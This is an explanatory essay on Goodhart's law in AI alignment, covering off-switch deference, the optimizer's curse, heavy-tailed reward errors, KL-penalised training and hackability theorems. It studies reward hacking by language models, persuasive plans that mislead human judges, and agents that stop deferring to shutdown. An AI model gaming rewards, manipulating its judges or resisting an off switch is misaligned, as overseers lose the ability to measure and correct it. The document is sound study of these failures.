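Yudkowsky described impact penalties as a "wide-open" problem in 2016. Some later proposals measure the loss of options instead of the movement of objects, so a flood that ruins irreplaceable books counts heavily. Researchers have tested such measures mainly in small simulated worlds, where it is much easier to specify what counts as an option.

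### Leaving the goal uncertain

Russell and his colleagues proposed a more thorough change, in which the machine no longer assumes its objective is correct. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2017), a robot tries to maximise value for a human but does not assume it can measure that value perfectly. If the human reaches for the off switch, the robot treats this as evidence about what the human values.

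Suppose the broom is considering another round of water, and the benefit to the owner could be anything from −40 to 60 with equal probability. (The numbers are from Russell's example about booking a hotel.) Pouring without asking is worth 10 on average. If the broom asks first, there is a 60% chance that the benefit is positive and the owner agrees, in which case it averages 30. Otherwise the owner refuses and the result is 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Hadfield-Menell and Russell's group proved that if the human approves exactly the actions that benefit them, deferring is never worse for the robot than acting alone, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or harm.

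Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that whether an agent does better by asking depends heavily on how reliable the human's answers are. Suppose the benefit ranges from −10 to 90, so that the broom is 90% sure the owner wants the water. Pouring at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. If the owner gives the wrong answer more than about 1.2% of the time, asking is worth less than pouring at once. If the broom were more confident, an even lower error rate would be enough to make asking worse. Neth also notes that some decision rules, including ones that give extra weight to the worst case, can lead an agent to avoid information, so such an agent might not ask even if the answers were reliable.

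A machine can reasonably overrule a person who is probably mistaken, provided its initial beliefs about human preferences are sound. Neth objects that the proposal was supposed to spare designers from specifying those preferences correctly, and specifying the right initial beliefs is presumably just as hard. He accepts the broader idea of teaching machines what people want as they go along, and in his paper on proxies he calls the off-switch problem arguably more tractable than finding the best proxy for every state of the world.

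Uncertainty about the proxy does not always change what an agent does. *All I know is Goodhart* considers an agent that knows its proxy may be wrong but thinks errors in either direction are equally likely. The possible errors cancel out in the expected score, so the agent maximises the proxy just as it would if it were certain. For example, a broom that thinks a wet floor is as likely to please its owner as to annoy him has no reason to keep the floor dry.

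Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* distinguishes the intended objective, V, from T, the formal target that designers tell the machine to learn about. U here means the machine's current estimate of T. A further objection is that learning brings U closer to T but does not bring T closer to V.

Suppose the designers define T as the owner's approval of the water level in the cauldron but forget the floor, so T differs from V. A young broom doesn't know which level the owner prefers. When he shouts "stop", the shout is evidence that the level may be wrong, and the broom stops. After much more observation, the broom knows exactly which level he approves of. If he now shouts because his feet are wet, the broom learns nothing new about T and carries on. The mistake in T was there from the start, but it did no harm while the broom was still uncertain.

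MIRI calls this the problem of fully updated deference, and has raised it as an objection to the work of Russell's group at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem with an AI that is unsure of humans' favourite colour but quite sure that they want a universe full of paperclips in that colour. The AI should be unsure whether humans want the paperclips at all.

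Defenders of goal uncertainty can reply that a machine which has correctly learned V no longer needs to defer, so the objection applies only if T is wrong. That is true, but safety then depends on the learning procedure reaching the right answer when the evidence is complete, and the critics had hoped that deference would protect people even if this procedure was faulty. Deference does provide some protection until the machine has settled what T is, and a broom with limited ability to learn might never settle it. The danger is greatest for a system that can become almost certain of T and can also reach states where T and V differ greatly.

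Designers could try to keep the machine permanently uncertain, but according to Arbital this has problems too. If no evidence can settle what T is, the machine may not treat the owner's shouts as evidence. A machine cautious enough to avoid every possible error might never fill the cauldron, and its programmers would then be tempted to switch off the caution in cases that looked safe.

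## When does selecting on a correlated measure do harm?

Even an agent that knows its objective is only an estimate makes a predictable error if it chooses the option with the highest estimate. Suppose an analyst compares three projects that are all worth exactly 0. Each estimate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, and is as likely to be too low as too high. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so on average the analyst expects to gain 0.85 from the chosen project but gains nothing. With a hundred worthless projects, the highest estimate averages 2.5. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who select this way should expect disappointment on average, even if every estimate is unbiased.

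Disappointment is not yet harm. The analyst ends up with a project worth 0, and no other choice would have been better. If the projects differ in value, the best one often wins on merit, and the average disappointment is smaller. (Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction revised the simulated figures for this effect but kept the pattern.)

Selection can start to do harm when some estimates are much less reliable than others. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, five actions are each worth 10, and the errors in their estimated values have a standard deviation of 2. Another five are each worth −20, and their errors have a standard deviation of 100. All the errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero.

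The highest of the five good estimates averages about 12.3. A bad action scores below 12.3 only if its error is below 32.3, or 0.323 standard deviations, which has probability 0.627. The probability that all five bad actions score below 12.3 is 0.627⁵, or about 0.097, so a bad action has the highest estimate about nine times in ten. The highest estimate averages about 99, but the true value of the selected action averages about −17. Picking an action at random would give −5 on average, so selecting on the estimates is worse than ignoring them.

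### Correcting the estimates

The Bayesian remedy is to pull each estimate towards what the analyst expected beforehand, and to pull harder when the estimate is less reliable. Suppose the analyst expects true values to average m, with a standard deviation of τ. For an estimate e whose error has a standard deviation of σ, and with normal distributions throughout,

corrected value = m + w(e − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

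In Yudkowsky's example, the ten true values average −5 and have a standard deviation of 15. For the reliable estimates, w is 225/229, or 0.98, so an estimate of 12 becomes 11.7. For the unreliable ones, w is 225/10,225, or 0.022, so an estimate of 96 becomes −2.8. A bad action would need a raw estimate above 750 to beat 11.7 after correction. That would take an error of more than seven standard deviations, so the correction removes almost all of the harm.

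The adjustment works this well because the analyst knew m, τ and both values of σ. If the analyst wrongly believes that every error has a standard deviation of 2, every estimate gets the same w, so the ranking does not change and a bad action still wins nine times in ten. A prior that is too wide causes a similar failure. If τ is set to 1,000, the unreliable estimates get a w of 0.99, and an estimate of 96 only falls to 95.

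*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post with the same title as the paper, notes that Smith and Winkler use hierarchical Bayesian analysis. In this method, the analyst uses the whole set of estimates to learn how widely true values vary, and so has less to guess. That helps when there are many comparable options. But Yudkowsky points out that a search over a very wide space will also find the options for which the analyst has most underestimated σ. The corrected value is then also an imperfect proxy.

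### Four mechanisms

Proxies can fail for reasons other than random error. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which optimisation can break the statistical relationship between a proxy and a goal.

They call the effect of random error regressional. Selecting for a high proxy value also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2018), gives the example of height and basketball. Height helps, but a random seven-foot person in their twenties would probably play worse than the best player, who in MIRI's account is only 6 feet 3 inches.

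The extremal mechanism operates when selection reaches cases where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for, so anyone who uses past readings to predict damage will underestimate the worst storms. The smile machine fails this way once it can build molecular smiley shapes.

In the causal case, somebody changes the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. For example, a teacher can raise pupils' grades by altering the register, but this does not teach the pupils anything. The failure comes from intervening on the grades, so a school that only selected pupils with high unaltered grades would still find good pupils.

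The adversarial mechanism requires another agent with its own aims. In the usual story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. The accountants in the capital-reserves case are another example.

The regressional mechanism is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it is also the mildest. If the errors are random and all options are equally hard to judge, the option with the highest proxy score is still the best bet. The other three mechanisms can make the highest-scoring option a bad one, and they often occur together. Checking a proxy on ordinary cases does little to reveal them.

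### One reward and three outputs

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, the economist Gans (2026) gives an example in which a language model has only three possible outputs for a prompt. The first has a quality (V) of 0.9 and the second 0.6, and the model produces each 49% of the time. The third is a hack with a quality of 0.4, which the model produces 2% of the time.

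The reward (U) is 60% quality and 40% a spurious feature that the people who supplied the training judgements happened to favour. The three outputs score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 on this feature, so their rewards are

- good output: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62
- middling output: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48
- hack: 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.64

With no selection, average quality is 0.49 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.743. The reward looks like a good proxy here because its correlation with quality is about 0.88.

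Best-of-n selection, with the reward as the score, picks the hack whenever it appears among the n draws. The hack is absent from all n draws with probability 0.98ⁿ, so it is picked with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The middling output is picked only if every draw is middling, which has probability 0.49ⁿ. The good output is picked in the remaining cases, with probability 0.98ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ.

For n = 5, 0.98⁵ is 0.904 and 0.49⁵ is 0.028, so the good output wins with probability 0.876, the middling one with probability 0.028 and the hack with probability 0.096. Average quality is 0.876 × 0.9 + 0.028 × 0.6 + 0.096 × 0.4, or about 0.84. For n = 100, 0.98¹⁰⁰ is 0.133 and 0.49¹⁰⁰ is practically zero, so average quality is 0.133 × 0.9 + 0.867 × 0.4, or about 0.47.

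| n | Good output wins | Middling output wins | Hack wins | Average U | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 5 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 9.6% | 0.618 | 0.843 |
| 20 | 66.8% | 0% | 33.2% | 0.627 | 0.734 |
| 100 | 13.3% | 0% | 86.7% | 0.637 | 0.466 |

Selection improves quality at first by removing the middling output, which is common, but does harm once it is strong enough to find the rare hack. Quality peaks at n = 4 and drops below its starting value at n = 19, while the reward keeps rising. The model and the reward function stay the same, so quality and reward diverge only because optimisation gets stronger.

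Gans himself considers training instead of best-of-n. The training raises the reward but penalises moving away from the original model. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the trained model comes to produce only the hack, and quality falls to 0.4.

The result depends on a small difference in score at the top of the ranking. If quality made up 62% of the reward instead of 60%, the good output would score 0.634 and the hack 0.628. Best-of-n would then raise quality towards 0.9, however large n became. The change would barely affect the correlation over ordinary outputs, so a designer who knew only the correlation could not tell which result to expect.

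### Independent errors and their tails

The hack is a case where the error depends on the output. A gentler assumption is that U = V + X, where X is an error that is independent of V. If V and X both have normal distributions and average zero, the expected value of an option with a proxy score of u is

E[V | U = u] = u × σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²),

where σ_V and σ_X are the standard deviations of V and X. The fraction is the weight w from the Bayesian correction. Expected V is a fixed share of u, so it rises for as long as u does.

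If σ_V is 1 and σ_X is 2, the share is one fifth. The best of 100 options then has an average U of 5.6 and an average V of 1.1, and the best of 10,000 has an average U of 8.6 and an average V of 1.7. Most of the gain in U is error, but selecting harder never lowers the average V. The correlation between U and V is only 0.45 here, lower than the 0.88 for Gans's reward, which did harm.

But this reassuring result depends on the shape of the normal distribution. An error is light-tailed if its extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast, as they do in a normal distribution, and heavy-tailed if they become rare more slowly. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) compares the ways a sum can become large. With two standard normal terms, a total of 4 is about 55 times as likely to come from 2 + 2 as from 4 + 0, comparing probability densities. With heavy-tailed terms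 whose density is proportional to exp(−√|x|), the 4 + 0 split is about twice as likely as 2 + 2. Large totals then come almost entirely from one term, and if the error has the heavier tail, that term is nearly always the error.

Another way to see this is to ask how much a higher V raises an option's chance of being selected. Say one option has V = 2, another has V = 0, and only options whose U exceeds a threshold t are kept. The first passes if its error exceeds t − 2, and the second passes if its error exceeds t. The table gives the ratio of their chances of passing when the error is normal with standard deviation 1, exponential (exceeding x with probability e^(−x)), or power-law (exceeding x with probability 1/x³).

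| Threshold t | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 720 | 7.4 | 8 |
| 10 | 80 million | 7.4 | 1.95 |
| 100 | about 10⁸⁶ | 7.4 | 1.06 |

A stricter threshold increasingly favours the better option when the error is normal, but when the error follows a power law, that advantage shrinks as the threshold rises, and in the limit the fact that an option passed gives no information about its value.

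Thomas and Kwa formalised this in two theorems, both of which assume that V and the error X are independent. If the error is heavy-tailed (strictly, subexponential, which is slightly stronger) and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, then the expected V of the options that pass returns to the average over all options as t goes to infinity. If the error's tail is lighter than exponential and V has no upper limit, then expected V grows without bound as t increases. When V has a sufficiently heavier tail than the error, selection eventually works almost entirely on V.

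The first result is less alarming than its name, catastrophic Goodhart, suggests. Under independence, a higher V can never lower an option's chance of passing, so selection is never worse on average than no selection. This is why every ratio in the table is at least 1. The loss is relative to the peak that moderate selection would have reached. That loss still matters to a designer who was relying on selection to make an unsafe system safe, because a return to the starting point would leave the system unsafe.

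El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reached similar conclusions by studying the correlation between U and V among only the top-scoring options. In the weak form of Goodhart's law, this correlation falls to zero and further optimisation is useless. In the strong form, it becomes negative and further optimisation reduces V.

In their clearest weak case, V is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential. Expected V plateaus past a certain threshold, consistent with the constant 7.4 in the table. With normal distributions, the correlation also goes to zero, but so slowly that they call the effect very weak, and expected V keeps rising.

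The strong form appears when the error follows a power law and V is bounded. When a power-law error exceeds a large number, it tends to do so by an amount proportional to that number. With the 1/x³ tail, errors above 10 average 15, and errors above 9 average 13.5. So at a threshold of 10, passing options with V = 0 have an average U of 15, while those with V = 1 average 14.5. The highest scores therefore tend to belong to the worse options. As selection gets stronger, expected V rises, then falls sharply, and ends at its average without selection.

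El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how narrowly one can safely select when errors have such tails. If U and V have a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about the top half of the options. At 0.99 it is about the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995. These figures apply to their power-law model, not to proxies in general, but they show that a correlation of 0.9 offers little reassurance when nobody has measured the tail.

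### Why a KL penalty does not rescue the heavy-tailed case

Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a language model so that its answers score higher with a reward model. To limit the damage from errors in the reward model, they subtract a penalty. The training maximises

E[U] − β × KL,

where KL is the KL divergence of the trained model from the original and β sets the size of the penalty. The hope is that a model which stays close to the original will stay where the reward is accurate.

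Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this hope fails if the reward is heavy-tailed under the original model. For any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy (a rule for what to output in each situation) reaches the target while staying within the limit. The proof constructs such a policy by moving a tiny amount of probability onto extremely high rewards.

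Suppose that the reward of the original model's answers exceeds x with a probability of 1/x³. An answer with a reward above a million then has a probability of q = 10⁻¹⁸. Change the model so that it gives such an answer with a probability of p = 10⁻⁵, or once in 100,000 times, and otherwise behaves as before. Answers above a million average 1.5 million, so the average reward rises by about 10⁻⁵ × 1,500,000 = 15. The KL divergence is approximately

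p × ln(p/q) − p = 10⁻⁵ × (29.9 − 1) ≈ 0.0003.

For comparison, keeping the best of 100 answers produces a KL divergence of up to about 3.6. If the designer of the trick aims instead for rewards above a billion in one of every 100 million answers, the gain is still 15 and the KL divergence is several hundred times smaller. This is because, at a given frequency, extreme rewards grow faster than the KL divergence needed to reach them. Nearly all the answers are unchanged, so V is unchanged too, provided that it has a light tail.

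The same trick is not worthwhile with an exponential tail, because raising the average reward by about 10 this way requires a KL divergence of about 10, no matter how rare and extreme the chosen answers are. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if V and the error are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty makes expected V grow without bound.

The theorem proves that some policies have a high reward, a tiny KL divergence and no improvement in V, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, the reward and the KL divergence are more likely to grow together, and V might grow too. They expect more trouble when developers hold the KL divergence at a set value, as some training methods do. In their toy model, an AI can vary the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it hacks the reward, and how extreme the hacks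 are. With the KL divergence fixed, it can make its hacks more extreme if it hacks less often or lets quality fall. Once the reward is large, letting quality fall increases the reward more than hacking less often does.

Capping the reward would prevent the failure but can create a new error. For example, financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a trading system with a capped reward would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses. Another remedy would be a penalty far larger than KL divergence for making rare outputs common.

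Whether this matters in practice depends on real reward models, and Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available ones, a small model based on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write), and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The small model's rewards on random text looked approximately normal, as did Starling's on the chatbot's text. Starling's rewards on random text were ambiguous.

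Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with very high rewards. The best ones scored only about 2.2, and the original chatbot would almost certainly never write them. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the original chatbot and would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Selecting among ordinary answers gives far more reward for the same KL divergence.

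This is fair evidence that enormous rewards were not easy to obtain in those two models. But the search covered a minute part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and tests on two modest models cannot show whether the same holds for larger models or for rewards from other sources, such as profit. A light-tailed reward also suggests, but does not prove, that the error is light-tailed.

### When the error depends on the value

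If the errors in these tests were light-tailed and independent of quality, selecting harder should have kept raising quality. But other researchers had already found that quality fell under strong optimisation against small reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent, although they allow that a better search might find heavier tails.

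There is good reason to doubt that a measure's error is independent of true quality in the cases people worry about most. Suppose an AI writes plans for safety research and expert judges rate them. Thomas and Kwa discuss a case of this kind, with V as a plan's true quality and U as its rating. For ordinary plans, a rating is a sensible opinion plus some noise. But if a plan is written with superhuman skill at persuasion, the text itself causes the judges' errors, so they may all err in the same direction. The plan may also be bad because its author put effort into persuasion instead of substance.

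A weak model could not have written such a plan, so tests on it would show errors that look like noise. The objection is therefore strongest when errors are light-tailed and the system has become much more capable, which is where the theorems would otherwise be most reassuring.

Thomas and Kwa accept that independence fails in practice. They expect ambitious plans to vary more in quality and to be harder to judge. The dependence sometimes helps, because a very good plan may be easier to check. A formal proof is the best example, since a computer can verify it.

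Dependence between V and the error can stop selection from raising V indefinitely, even when the error is always light-tailed and averages zero at every level of V. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. When V lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with a variance of 4, and outside that band there is no error. If the error had the same variance but were fully independent of V, expected V would grow without bound as selection strengthened. In their example it approaches a limit, even though the proxy is exact for every option with V above 1. They give this limit as 0, but it is in fact 1, because the options at the top of the band need the least luck to reach a high score.

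Selection does harm if the band is moved so that the error occurs only when V is between −2 and −1, which makes the options that are hard to judge also bad ones. The proxy is still unbiased at every level of V, and its correlation with V is 0.8. Among options with U of at least 2, V averages about 1.6. At a threshold of 3 the average drops to 0.5, at 4 it is −1.0, and at 5 it is −1.2. As the threshold rises further, the average settles at −1, well below the average of 0 for no selection. Superb options are so rare that a score of 5 is hundreds of times more likely to come from a bad option with a large positive error. Yudkowsky's example of ten actions has the same structure, since the bad options there also had the least reliable estimates.

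The damage can even be unlimited. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of V, but its tail is heavier when V is lower. As selection gets stronger, expected V goes to minus infinity. They built the example to show the worst case, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur, but it does show that an unbiased proxy with a small error can be unsafe to optimise.

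El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a milder and more familiar situation, in which an algorithm recommends content to a user whose declared tastes drift towards whatever the user has already seen. The designers choose the algorithm's one setting by testing it on a simulated user whose tastes drift too slowly. Across 100,000 settings, test scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the real user's scores. The best setting for the real user scored 56,539, but the setting with the best test score got only 986 from the real user. El-Mhamdi and Hoang caution that such a simple simulation is not compelling evidence about deployed systems, but the source of the error is realistic, since recommendations do change the people who receive them.

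Averaging ten judges' ratings would shrink the errors if they were independent across judges. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that an average is still as heavy-tailed as its worst component, so averaging delays the problem without removing it. With the 1/x³ tail, an average of ten ratings is only about a hundredth as likely as a single rating to have an error of a given extreme size, but a strong enough search will still find one. A median is more robust, because about half of the judges would have to make an extreme error together. A sufficiently persuasive plan could cause this, since all ten judges read the same text.

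## Why can intended reward rise and then fall in reinforcement learning?

Best-of-n chooses among finished answers, whereas reinforcement learning gradually adjusts a policy, which determines the action a system, usually called an agent, takes in each state. After each action, the agent receives a numerical reward and moves to another state, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward. If there are finitely many states and actions, and the next state depends only on the current state and action, every policy corresponds to a point in a many-sided solid called a polytope. The shape of this solid explains how training on a proxy reward, U, can first raise the intended reward, V, and then lower it.

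### Policies as points in a polytope

Suppose a delivery robot can drive fast or slowly. On each trip the ground is dry or wet with equal probability, whatever the robot did before. A policy then produces four combinations of state and action, and we can count how often each occurs. Later visits usually count for less: a visit at step t has weight γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The visit frequency of action a in state s is

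η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ × P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t).

With γ = 0.9, the weights add up to 10, so the robot makes five weighted visits to dry ground and five to wet ground. If it drives fast on one trip in five, whatever the weather, it makes one weighted visit to "dry, fast", four to "dry, slow", one to "wet, fast" and four to "wet, slow".

If reward depends only on the state and action, a policy's expected total reward is the sum of each state-action pair's reward multiplied by its visit frequency. The total is therefore linear in the visit frequencies for every such reward function. It is generally not linear in the policy's action probabilities, because an agent's present actions affect which states it meets later.

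Visit frequencies cannot be negative, and the visits to each state must equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the visits that lead into it. Both conditions are linear, so the frequencies that satisfy them form a polytope. Every point in it corresponds to some policy, which we can recover by dividing η(s, a) by the total visits to s. The corners correspond to deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state.

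With |S| states and |A| actions, the polytope has |S| × (|A| − 1) dimensions, so the robot's polytope has two. Let x be the share of dry trips on which the robot drives fast, and y the share of wet trips on which it does. Since the robot cannot affect the weather, x and y can each take any value from 0 to 1, and the polytope is a square.

Finding the best policy for U is therefore a linear program, and some corner is always optimal, as it was for the workshop's tables and chairs. Edge instantiation is about the corner where U is highest, while decoupling concerns the route training takes to get there. The policy the owner wants may also be a corner, such as "drive fast only when it is dry". Problems arise when U and V have different best corners.

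### Can any proxy be safe to increase?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when raising a proxy reward U could never lower the intended reward V. They call U and V hackable, relative to a set of policies, if U and V rank some pair of policies in the set in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. A tie does not count as an opposite order, so an unhackable proxy may rate two policies as equal even when one has a higher V.

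Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot simply decides which rooms to clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Ignoring differences in the rooms' values can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen.

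Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent may adopt any policy, a proxy U is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as V does or one of the two rewards is constant. If neither is constant, each increases fastest in one direction in the polytope. Unless these directions coincide, an agent in the interior can move in a direction that raises U and lowers V. U and V then rank the policies before and after that move in opposite orders.

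Limiting the agent to good policies does not help, because the theorem still holds for the set of all policies whose scores are within a fixed distance of the best, however small. It also holds for the set of nearly deterministic policies. Both sets have volume in the space of policies, which leaves room to move in every direction.

For a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic ones, however, Skalse and colleagues showed that there is always a non-constant unhackable proxy whose ranking differs from V's. Their proof gradually rotates V's direction and stops when two policies tie, before their order reverses. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line.

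The delivery robot shows the difference. Suppose a fast trip on dry ground is worth 2 to the owner, a fast trip on wet ground is worth −3 because parcels break, and slow trips are worth 0. A proxy that only subtracts a point for each fast wet trip never reverses the order of the four deterministic policies, but it can reverse the order of policies that vary the robot's behaviour. Driving fast on every dry trip and on a tenth of wet ones gives a V of 2 − 0.3 = 1.7 per pair of trips (one dry, one wet), while always driving slowly gives 0. The proxy scores the slow policy higher, at 0 compared with −0.1.

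Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. A single reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if their V differs only slightly or training would never come across them. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy is hackable if some policy would solve climate change but leave the dishes dirty, though this reversal is of no practical concern. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a narrower definition, under which a policy optimised for the proxy counts as hacking only if its V is lower than that of a chosen base policy. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that training will do harm.

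*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves the theorem with a more general argument that also covers an agent with the right reward but a wrong model of its surroundings. Such an agent will also misrank some pair of policies, and the mistake can be larger the further ahead it plans. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model's predicted probabilities are off by at most 0.001. With γ = 0.9, the agent plans about 10 steps ahead, and a simple version of the bound limits the mistake to about 0.1 out of a possible 10. With γ = 0.99, it plans about 100 steps ahead, and the limit rises to about 10 out of a possible 100.

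### What happens when training meets a face

Hackability means that a bad move exists, but training might never make it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) studies the path that training is likely to take. It measures the distance between two rewards as the angle between their directions of fastest increase within the polytope. At 0° the rewards rank all policies identically, and at 180° they rank them in reverse order.

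They assume that training roughly follows steepest ascent, which always moves in the direction that raises U fastest. In the interior of the polytope, this is U's own direction. If the angle between U and V is less than 90°, both rewards rise at first. Eventually the path meets a face of the polytope, where some action's frequency has reached zero and can't fall further. The path then turns and follows the face in a direction that still raises U but may lower V.

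Let the robot's proxy be worth 2 for a fast dry trip and 1 for a fast wet trip, because the proxy measures time saved and ignores breakages. Per pair of trips,

U = 2x + y and V = 2x − 3y.

The angle between U and V is about 83°. Suppose the robot starts by driving fast on one trip in five in either kind of weather. Steepest ascent then raises x by twice as much as y until x reaches 1.

| Policy | x | y | U | V |
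|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Path meets the face x = 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Best corner for U | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Best corner for V | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

V rises at first because the gain from fast dry trips outweighs the extra breakages. Once the robot drives fast on every dry trip, it can raise U further only by driving fast more often on wet ground, so V falls well below its starting value.

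V need not fall when the path reaches a face. The perpendicular to the face x = 1 is 26.6° from U's direction, and if the angle between U and V were smaller than this, V would keep rising along the face. In larger polytopes the path may meet many faces, and V could start to fall at any of these turns. Karwowski and colleagues prove that U's gain per unit of distance never increases along the path. The path therefore turns further from U's direction as training goes on, and a given difference between U and V becomes more likely to make V fall.

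### How often V fell

To see how common the pattern is, Karwowski and colleagues generated many small artificial environments. Some were square grids, up to 14 cells on a side, that an agent moves around. Some of these grids had a particular path without penalties, and in others the agent could slip off a cliff. The rest were branching trees and environments with 2 to 512 states and random transitions between them. The researchers drew pairs of random rewards, used one as V, and mixed it with the other in varying proportions to make ten proxies.

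They varied optimisation strength by adding a bonus for random behaviour to the proxy and then shrinking the bonus, and repeated the tests with a second method. The environment, and so the range of possible policies, stayed the same as optimisation got stronger. V rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. V fell further when the angle between the rewards was larger, and tended to peak later when the proxy was closer to V. The number of states had no significant effect.

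The 19.3% figure does not apply to real tasks, because it depends on how the researchers sampled and mixed the rewards, and people do not choose proxies at random. It also includes falls of any size, and small falls were much more common than large ones.

### Stopping before the fall

The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designers don't know V but know that its angle from U is at most θ. If the next step is at an angle φ to U's direction, its angle to V's direction is at most φ + θ. The step cannot lower V as long as this sum is no more than 90°. In terms of quantities that can be measured during training, the designers should stop when

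(gain in U) / (distance moved in the polytope) < sin θ × ‖U‖,

where ‖U‖ is the gain in U per unit of distance when moving directly in U's direction.

For the delivery robot, ‖U‖ is √5, or 2.24. The first stretch gains 2.24 per unit of distance, and the stretch along the face gains only 1. With θ at 83°, the threshold is 2.22, so the robot stops at the face, where V is 0.2. This is the highest V on its path, though far below the 2 it could get by driving fast only on dry ground.

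Karwowski and colleagues proved that if θ is at least as large as the true angle, V never falls before the stopping point. Under steepest ascent, the stopping point also has the highest worst-case V of any point along the path. In their experiments, the stopping rule prevented every fall in V.

Stopping early lost V compared with optimising U fully, by an average of about 10% in the random environments, 20% in the trees, 30% in the plain grids and over 40% in the grids with a path or a cliff. This happened because V would not have fallen in four cases out of five, so stopping early in those cases could only forgo further gains. For example, if the delivery robot's owner valued fast dry trips at 1 and fast wet trips at 2, the same rule would leave V at 2.2, whereas full optimisation would raise it to 3.

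A commenter on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a LessWrong forum post introducing the paper, thought the rule would usually stop training too early to be useful. In his example, the video-game character Mario earns points for moving right. Moving right also makes him more likely to fall into the first pit, so a reward for falling into pits would also rise at first. To protect that reward, training would have to stop before Mario learned to jump. Another commenter correctly replied that a bound on the angle can exclude such opposed rewards, but agreed that how to obtain the bound is a big question. If the designers set θ too low, V can fall as far as it would have without the rule.

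Whenever the rule would stop training, designers who can consult an expensive but accurate judge of V can instead use the judge to improve U, which reduces θ, and then continue training. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this process ends at the best policy for V if the judge's corrections become exact in the limit. It resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's interactive scheme, but adds a test for when the proxy needs replacing.

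### From small polytopes to large networks

A neural network cannot represent every policy in a large polytope. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of ten tokens, and an unrestricted policy could choose its next-token probabilities separately after each one. Even a network with a trillion parameters can represent only the policies on a curved surface inside that polytope. The surface has no volume, so Skalse and colleagues' theorem does not apply to it directly.

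This doesn't make the network's proxy safe. Skalse and colleagues describe two infinite sets of policies without volume, only one of which allows an interesting unhackable proxy. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) applies their definition of hackability to language models trained by reinforcement learning. Under that definition, a proxy is hackable if it and the intended reward rank just one pair of reachable models in opposite order.

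Training may also take a different route through the polytope. Each update changes the network's behaviour in many states at once, so training cannot simply follow steepest ascent. V could fall from the first step even if the angle is below 90°, or training could get stuck before it reaches the face where V would have started to fall. For this reason, one commenter on LessWrong warned that the results do not establish that V will fall in language-model training. The stopping test still works for any two policies, because it doesn't depend on how training got from one to the other, but for a large network it would require estimating the visit frequencies from samples, which takes a lot of computation and gives noisy results.

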